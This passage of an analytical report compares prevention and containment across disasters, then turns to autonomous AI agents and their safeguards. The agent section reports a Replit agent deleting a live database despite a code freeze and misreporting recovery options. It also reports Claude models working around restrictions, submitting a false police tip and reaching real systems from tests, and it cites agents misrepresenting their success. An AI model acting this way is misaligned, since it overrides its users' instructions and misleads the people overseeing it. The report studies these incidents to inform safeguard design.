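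The voting results also complicate the idea that people simply overlook measures taken before a disaster. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. They gave no detectable credit for relief that helped whole communities, such as clearing debris, even though it also came after the disaster. Voters may care more about being paid personally than about whether the money is spent before or after a disaster. The data couldn't settle this, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

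Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gave Healy and Malhotra another reason for the growth in relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the government's failure to help victims, and the agency responded to that criticism.

### The seven cases side by side

The explanations are easier to judge against all seven cases together. In the table, "daily cost" means the work, delay or lost income that containment causes when nothing is going wrong.

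| Case | What organizations favored | Who bore the harm | Daily cost of containment | Evidence of motive | What changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | No clear preference; most large firms have basic segmentation | The organization, its customers or patients | High: blocked connections and constant rule changes | Practitioners' fear of outages, in sellers' surveys | Breaches and regulation |
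| Ransomware recovery | Backups, but fewer realistic tests | Mostly the victim, sometimes its suppliers | Low for backups, higher for tests | One board didn't know its company couldn't recover | Attacks, insurers and testing rules |
| Staged software changes | Testing before release | Customers and the supplier | Moderate: extra work and some delay | Cloudflare's account of the effort involved | Large outages, then a shared tool |
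| Firebreaks | Response | Residents, people breathing smoke, taxpayers | Moderate: upkeep and smoke from controlled burns | Mostly inferred from budgets and voting | A separate firefighting reserve and temporary funding |
| Bank ring-fencing | Cheap funding for investment banking | Taxpayers, and depositors without a rescue | High: more expensive funding and duplicate management | Inferred from what banks saved | Law |
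| Oil-well capping | Prevention, according to executives | BP, Gulf residents and wildlife | Low: equipment waiting in port | Testimony after the spill | A drilling suspension, then regulation |
| Nuclear accident measures | Prevention and containment buildings; Japan neglected later additions | Residents and the operator | Low once installed | TEPCO's account after Fukushima | Law |

The preference for prevention over containment is fairly clear only in the cases of software changes and oil wells, although BP's preventive work was also poor. TEPCO showed a similar preference when it reviewed foreign accidents, but it also neglected its tsunami defenses.

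The daily burden of a containment measure explains more of the cases than any psychological bias does. Companies readily buy backups that run by themselves, and reactor operators can leave a containment building in place for decades. Network segmentation, staged changes, controlled burns and ring-fencing all impose burdens that somebody notices long before a disaster. The capping stack doesn't fit this explanation, because the oil companies didn't have one even though keeping it in port would have interrupted nobody's work.

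The oil companies' problem was closer to Cloudflare's, since nobody was responsible for providing something that several users could share. This was also partly true of the boundaries between hospitals on Ireland's health network. Such a gap in responsibility can lead users to favor prevention when each can buy it separately but they have to share containment. When they also share prevention, they may neglect both.

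In most of the cases, harm falls on outsiders, but this usually weakens the incentive for prevention as well as for containment. Other explanations fit only one case well. The fear of admitting that an accident could happen has direct support only in TEPCO's account, and the old rule that let firefighting costs drain the thinning budget applies only to wildfires.

None of the cases gives direct evidence that people rejected containment because they wanted zero risk. The closest evidence is TEPCO's confidence that Japanese plants could withstand the worst conceivable tsunami.

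Low spending on containment was sometimes defensible. This is clearest for filters on US reactor vents and a relief well beside every new oil well, which would have cost far more than they were expected to save. Microsegmentation across a whole company and fuel breaks in chaparral may also cost more than they are worth. The case against ring-fencing is reasonable if the Bank of England's resolution powers are reliable.

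### What disasters leave out

Most of these cases became well known because something went badly wrong, which makes weak containment look more common than it is. Suppose 4,000 companies divide evenly into four groups according to whether their prevention is good or poor and whether they have containment. Companies with good prevention have a 1% chance of a failure each year, and the others have a 4% chance. A failure becomes a disaster one time in ten with containment and nine times in ten without it.

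| Companies (1,000 of each) | Failures a year | Disasters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Good prevention, containment | 10 | 1 |
| Good prevention, no containment | 10 | 9 |
| Poor prevention, containment | 40 | 4 |
| Poor prevention, no containment | 40 | 36 |

Of the 50 disasters, 45 happen at companies without containment. Someone who studied only disasters would find that 90% of the companies lacked containment and 80% had poor prevention, even though half of all companies have containment. Inquiries into Equifax, Ireland's health service, the British Library, BP and Fukushima all found weaknesses in both prevention and containment. Studying only disasters would produce this pattern whether or not organizations in general favor prevention.

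Successful containment is also easy to overlook, because incidents that stay small, such as an intrusion that gets no further than one office laptop, rarely prompt a public inquiry. Three Mile Island is an exception, since it led to a public inquiry even though the containment building worked.

Random surveys avoid this problem. The British survey of businesses, for example, gives a much more favorable picture of backups than ransomware disasters do. But few businesses in such a survey have suffered a severe attack, so it can't show how well their containment would work. A better study would cover every failure in an industry, even those that did little harm, and record what measures each organization had in place beforehand.

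### How long the remedies lasted

Legal duties have the longest record. The US requirement for reactor containment is more than 50 years old, and the one for well-capping equipment has remained in place through two revisions. By contrast, the British government began loosening the ring-fencing of banks six years after it took full effect. Ring-fencing was equally binding, but its cost recurs every year, whereas a reactor building costs little to keep after the large expense of adding it. A legal duty may therefore last longer when the ongoing cost of compliance is low.

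Voluntary promises have done worse. TEPCO largely stopped adding severe-accident measures after 2002, and Cloudflare's promise in 2019 didn't prevent similar outages in 2025. Cloudflare's shared tool should be harder to neglect, but it is too new to judge. The oil industry's shared capping system is older, but regulation supports it, so its survival doesn't show that sharing alone would have been enough.

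Organizations need to repeat rehearsals because staff leave and systems change. The EU's yearly recovery tests for financial firms are too new to show whether firms will keep them realistic. Insurers can ask about backups and tests at each policy renewal, but their influence ends if the company doesn't buy insurance.

Public concern after a disaster can fade much faster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys cited by Healy and Malhotra. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so part of the drop may not be real. A project to improve the city's levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. Its planned completion date had slipped from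 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008.

Preparedness may keep more support if people can see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. The program later received credit for limiting the damage there.

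## Autonomous AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately, and the agent may repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. Because agents are new, the companies building and using them are still deciding what limits to put on them.

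### Kinds of safeguard

The table sorts the main safeguards, taking the failure to be an agent attempting a harmful action.

| Safeguard | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Prevention | Teaching a model to ask before it deletes files |
| Testing | Prevention | Trying the agent on risky tasks before release |
| Filters | Prevention | Screening out malicious instructions hidden in a web page |
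| Monitoring | Detection | Software that flags unusual actions for a person to check |
| Narrow permissions | Containment | Access to read invoices but not to pay them |
| Isolated workspace (sandbox) | Containment | A separate computer with no connection to live systems |
| Caps on spending and actions | Containment | At most 50 refunds an hour |
| Reversible changes | Containment | Deleted files that stay recoverable for 30 days |
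| Short-lived credentials | Containment | An access key that expires after an hour |
| Staged release | Containment | A new version that handles 1% of customers first |
| A working stop | Containment | A switch that cuts off the agent's access |

If failure instead meant losing a database, a permission that keeps the agent out of the database would count as prevention. Developers often use "prevention" this way.

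Written instructions to an agent are a form of prevention. Telling an agent not to delete anything makes a deletion less likely, but the agent can still do it. Removing its permission to delete limits the harm even when it doesn't follow the instruction. For the same reason, canceling an agent's credentials stops it more reliably than sending it a message to halt.

### What a cap is worth

The harm from a fault depends on how fast the agent works, how much each wrong action costs and how long people take to stop it:

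harm = actions per hour × damage per action × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose a company's agent handles refunds, and a fault makes it send $200 to the wrong customer 1,000 times an hour. If staff notice after six hours, the company has lost

1,000 × $200 × 6 = $1,200,000

If the payment system accepts only 50 refunds an hour from the agent, the loss is

50 × $200 × 6 = $60,000

The cap doesn't make the fault less likely or help anyone notice it. Faster detection would also reduce the loss, and it works well alongside the cap. The table also includes a case in which nobody notices the fault for 30 days.

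| Limit on refunds | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed after 6 hours | Noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $1.2 million | $144 million |
| 50 an hour | $10,000 | $60,000 | $7.2 million |
| 50 an hour, and 300 in total before a person reviews them | $10,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

An hourly cap lets damage accumulate until somebody notices the fault, while a limit on the total stops it even if nobody does. An access key that expires after an hour has a similar effect to a total limit, provided that a person has to renew it. If the agent can renew its own key automatically, the expiry does not end the fault.

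The cost of the cap depends on how many refunds the company needs to issue. If the agent normally issues about 30 an hour, a cap of 50 will rarely block any. But if the company needs 1,000 an hour, the cap blocks 950 of them, or 1.9 million over 2,000 working hours a year. With a 2% yearly chance of the six-hour fault, the cap saves an average of $22,800 a year, so it would be worth having only if blocking a refund cost the company less than about 1.2 cents.

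A company like that might do better to make refunds reversible. If it held each payment for a day and could cancel a wrong one for $5, undoing all 6,000 would cost $30,000. The agent would work just as fast, but customers would get their money a day later.

### The deleted database at Replit, 2025

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's published account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

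Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says that nothing in Replit's system could enforce the freeze. The agent also had direct access to live data because the development and published versions of the app used the same database, a possibility Lemkin had never considered.

Replit did have backups. The agent wrongly reported that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that a customer could restore an entire project with one click. It calls the affair overblown and criticizes Lemkin for believing the agent. That is fair, since he got his data back, but he almost gave up on it, and a company shouldn't have to rely on the system that caused the damage to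 find out whether it can recover.

| Missing in July 2025 | Added or announced afterwards |
|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Automatic separation, with the agent working on the development database |
| A freeze that the agent couldn't override | A planning-only mode, which SaaStr doubts would truly enforce a freeze |
| Reliable information about recovery | Access for the agent to Replit's own documentation, and a better restore function |

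Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced the changes within days. The separation of databases was in beta testing and due to reach all users within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit now documents this separation as standard, and it keeps development changes from directly altering live data.

Replit had probably underinvested in containment, since software companies have long kept development and live databases apart and Replit could introduce the separation quickly. The quick release could also mean that Replit had already been working on it. Nobody has published what the separation cost or how often the agent damaged live data, so outsiders can't weigh the cost against the damage.

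The case also resembles Cloudflare's situation before the company built its tool for staged changes. Each of Replit's customers could have set up a second database, but many used the service because they were not software engineers. Replit could solve the problem once for all of them.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency.

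On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a form with a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic and the police made the case public 83 days later. Evidently the test's setup did not prevent the model from submitting real forms. Letting it read live pages but fill in only copies of them would have kept the tip from reaching the police.

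Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In such tests, a model probes or attacks a practice system. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The containment Anthropic had planned was therefore not in place.

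Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that should have been included. When staff found those in August, they discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January, according to a later Anthropic assessment. Detection had taken about seven months, so a limit that worked only until somebody noticed the incident would not have been enough.

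According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built an automatic classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These containment steps work only if the classifier detects the behavior.

The October report led Anthropic to switch off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said the new tools blocked every case it had described. That test was necessary but easy, because engineers already knew about those cases when they checked the tools.

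Anthropic had turned on internet access for some tests so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks, and cutting off that access makes such grading harder. The company accepted this drawback within months of finding the incidents, although it described the harm as minimal. It may have feared a worse incident later or been responding to criticism.

Anthropic's own review of sandboxes also found configuration errors that models had used, though none compromised outside systems. In recent tests run inside its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it shouldn't. These findings support the complaint that containment may not work when needed, which also applied to backups, more than the complaint that organizations don't buy it. However, Anthropic investigated itself, and Rijo notes that the October report doesn't say how many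 incidents or transcripts it covers, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### How often agents fail

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. A company that ran 1,000 similar sessions a month could expect this in about 20 of them. The study doesn't measure how much harm the false reports did, but it suggests that a company should check important results itself, as Lemkin eventually did with his database.

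Tests before release don't reliably predict these rates. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task encountered a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a developer relying on such tests might overestimate the probability of failure and spend too much on safety. A developer could also underestimate it and spend too little. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent's test score therefore depends partly on how the model interprets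 the test's purpose.

Detection can't fully make up for this uncertainty, because people can miss a failure for months, as Anthropic did when its first search overlooked the January incident. A cap on refunds or a separate database can limit the damage even if nobody has an accurate estimate of the failure rate or understands why the agent failed.

### What developers and deployers have in place

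*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, is the most detailed independent survey of agents on the market. It covers 30 widely used agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, and is based on public documents and comments from developers, not on tests of the agents.

| Publicly documented feature | Kind | Agents out of 30 |
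|---|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Containment | 20 |
| An isolated workspace | Containment | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools and actions | Containment | 8 |
| Defenses against malicious instructions in what the agent reads | Prevention | 7 |
| Internal safety test results | Prevention | At most 5 |
| Testing by an outside party | Prevention | 3 |

If anything, these figures contradict the usual claim, since more agents had a documented way to stop them than had published test results. But the figures don't measure how developers divide their money. Developers presumably run many tests they don't publish, and a pause button is useful to customers even when nothing has gone wrong. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they saw no public information, so a feature recorded that way may still exist. Only four developers gave them substantive comments.

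Some gaps look more serious. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n could run on their own but had no documented way to be stopped. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who must halt every agent to stop a faulty one has a reason to wait, and delay does more harm when an agent makes 1,000 mistakes an hour.

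An agent without a stop function isn't necessarily dangerous, though. HubSpot's agents work mainly in a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside it. By default a person has to approve their actions, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, visits outside websites and acts without further approval once a user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that it runs in isolation. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, runs on a separate virtual computer with limited network access and asks the user before steps such as making a payment.

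Business customers often have to add the limits themselves. Of the 13 agents that Staufer and colleagues classified as business platforms, seven offered optional safeguards but had no documented sandbox. Leaving the choice to customers can be sensible, because a hospital and a shoe shop need different limits. But customers can't inspect the underlying model, and the platform's developer can't foresee every use, so each may assume the other has dealt with a risk.

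DSIT's survey of British businesses is the best random survey of deployers, but it contains little about agents. DSIT first asked about AI in 2025 and found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting or actively considering them. Of these two groups combined, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

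The 24% figure is probably too low for businesses that already use AI, since some of those still considering it had nothing to protect yet. If all the businesses with security practices had already adopted AI, the share among adopters would be 0.24 × 31 ÷ 21, or about 35%. That is the highest share consistent with the survey, and it would still leave most adopters without any specific security practices.

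Even so, the survey doesn't establish underinvestment. An "AI tool" could be a chatbot that rewrites emails, for which a shop may need no special security. The question also doesn't separate prevention from containment, and it leaves out general measures that limit an agent's harm just as well. For example, the 88% of businesses with backups may be able to recover files that an agent deletes. To show underinvestment, researchers would need data that no survey has collected on what access each agent has, what its limits cost and how much harm they avert.

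### What frameworks and laws require

Half of the agents in the Index come from developers that refer to a safety framework, a company's own policy for managing the risks of its AI, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies require work before a failure, mainly testing models for dangerous abilities and strengthening safeguards when a model has them. The safeguards are largely preventive because they make it harder for criminals to get the model's help with a weapon or to steal the model.

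Frameworks have paid less attention to what an agent might do on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) stated that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly for serious misuse by people. The report was practice for requirements on autonomous actions that might apply later. It judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. The testing organization METR independently reviewed the report. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

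Laws add duties after a failure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act covers catastrophic risks, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people, so an incident like the deletion of Lemkin's database would fall far below its threshold.

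The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring containment. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. Organizations using such a system must suspend it if they find it presents a serious risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, which would not cover most agents that write code or handle email.

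| Rule | Before a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities, strengthen safeguards, protect the model from theft | Depends on the company |
| California's 2025 Act | Publish a framework and follow it | Report critical incidents |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model | Report serious incidents |
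| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Human oversight, a way to stop the system, records of its operation | Report serious incidents, suspend use if necessary |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No specific measures | Compensate people harmed by a defective product |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how much an agent may spend, send or delete. That may be the right approach, because a cap that suits one business would be far too restrictive for another. A law could instead require companies to set their own limits and test them, as EU financial firms must already do with their recovery plans.

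IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. If companies respond by limiting what their agents can access, that would be another case of containment following a public failure.

### Liability and insurance

When an agent harms the business using it, the contract largely determines who pays. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to a customer to about a year's fees. If the company in the refund example pays $20,000 a year for its agent, the supplier would owe at most $20,000, whether the fault cost $1.2 million or $60,000. The cap on refunds therefore saves the customer $1.14 million but saves the supplier nothing in damages.

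This has the same effect as an oil company's liability limit, except that the customer bears the loss and can set the cap itself or choose a supplier that offers one. The customer's incentive is sound as long as it knows about the risk, which Lemkin did not. The supplier also wants to keep its customers, and Replit acted quickly even though the data had already been recovered.

People with no contract are in a weaker position. A website owner whose server runs an agent's commands never agreed to the test and couldn't set its limits. A small company's agent might also cause more harm than the company could pay for, which gives the company less reason to contain that harm. The largest AI developers have far more assets to lose, so this problem affects them mainly in a catastrophe.

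The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the maker was negligent. Because the directive doesn't cap total compensation, it gives software makers a reason to reduce the size of a loss as well as its probability. However, it doesn't cover data used only for professional purposes, such as SaaStr's database.

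Insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. A company whose policy has such an exclusion would have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, so by Ehrlich and Becker's reasoning it should spend more on containment.

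That works only for companies that know what their policy covers and have enough assets to fear the loss. DSIT found that 47% of British businesses had some insurance against cyber risks and that 22% didn't know whether they had any. A policy written for attacks may not pay when a company's own agent deletes its files. Exclusions also remove an outside check. An insurer that covered agents could ask about spending caps and tested restores before setting a price, as insurers already ask about backups.

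### Which earlier explanations carry over

Agents are useful largely because of the systems and data they can access, so the daily burden of limits matters here as it did for network segmentation. An agent that can't open the customer database can't answer a customer's question about an order. Requiring a person to approve each action is particularly time-consuming. If each approval takes 30 seconds, 1,000 actions take more than eight hours of staff time. People who have to approve that many requests are also likely to stop reading them.

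This explains weak limits better than a general preference for prevention does. It also predicts that companies will quickly adopt separate databases, expiring keys and recoverable files once platforms supply them by default, because these interfere little with an agent's work. Narrow permissions and approvals should spread more slowly. Replit's changes fit this pattern, but a single company is limited evidence.

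TEPCO feared that preparing for a core meltdown would suggest its reactors were unsafe. A company selling an agent as a replacement for office staff might likewise hesitate to recommend that customers limit it to 50 refunds an hour. No published statement shows a developer withholding a limit for this reason. Replit advertised its new limits, and Anthropic publicly reported its own failures. Business customers may prefer a supplier that offers limits, in which case the fear would be misplaced.

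Like the earlier disasters, the incidents at Replit and Anthropic can't show whether most deployers have too little containment. Companies could automatically count the harmful actions that permissions and other limits block, which would show how often containment works.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Containment can do little about some harms once they have begun. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. If thieves steal and share the weights, the developer can't recall the copies, revoke access or make users keep the original safeguards. The same is true if a developer publishes the weights and later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

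Suppose the theft of a model would do $1 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Halving that chance would save an average of $5 million a year. If everything the developer could do to prepare for the aftermath would reduce the harm by only 2%, it would save an average of $200,000 a year. Prevention should then get most of the money, and a budget split 25 to 1 in its favor would not be a sign of bias.

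Limits can still help before the theft is complete. Weights are very large files, so a developer can slow the copying by restricting how much data leaves the computers that store them. At 1.25 gigabytes a second, an intruder could copy 1,000 gigabytes in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the copying would take 100 days, which gives staff time to find the intruder. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. These controls contain a break-in, but they count as prevention if the failure is defined as the loss of the weights.

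Smaller actions by agents can be just as permanent. A confidential email can't be taken back once its recipients have read it, and the police can't recover hours spent on a false tip. A payment may be reversible for only a day. Deployers can let an agent take reversible actions freely and require human approval for the few that are permanent. In the refund example, a person could approve only the payments that leave the company immediately.

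Sorting actions by whether they can be undone requires predicting their effects, and an action that looks harmless may have permanent ones. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists and works. If an agent's worst actions on a task are both permanent and hard to predict, the only reliable protection may be not to use the agent for that task.

### Limits that give false confidence

A limit can also make people less careful. Suppose a sandbox would reduce the harm from a failure by 90%, and a company that trusts it lets its agents attempt ten times as many risky tasks. If the sandbox works, the expected loss is the same as before, and the company gets more done. But if there is a one in five chance that somebody has configured the sandbox wrongly and it does nothing, the expected loss becomes

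10 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.8

times what it was without the sandbox. The company would have been safer with no sandbox and its old caution, though it would also have finished less work.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how this can happen. The people running them relied on the test network being isolated from the internet, but it wasn't. Asking a model to attack a practice system is reasonable on an isolated network and much less so on the open internet.

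This is a reason to test an agent's limits, just as companies should test their backups. A deployer can put a dummy record in the live database and check that the agent's account cannot delete it, or have the agent start a harmless task and time how long it takes to stop it. These checks take little effort, but staff have to repeat them whenever someone changes the agent's tools or permissions.
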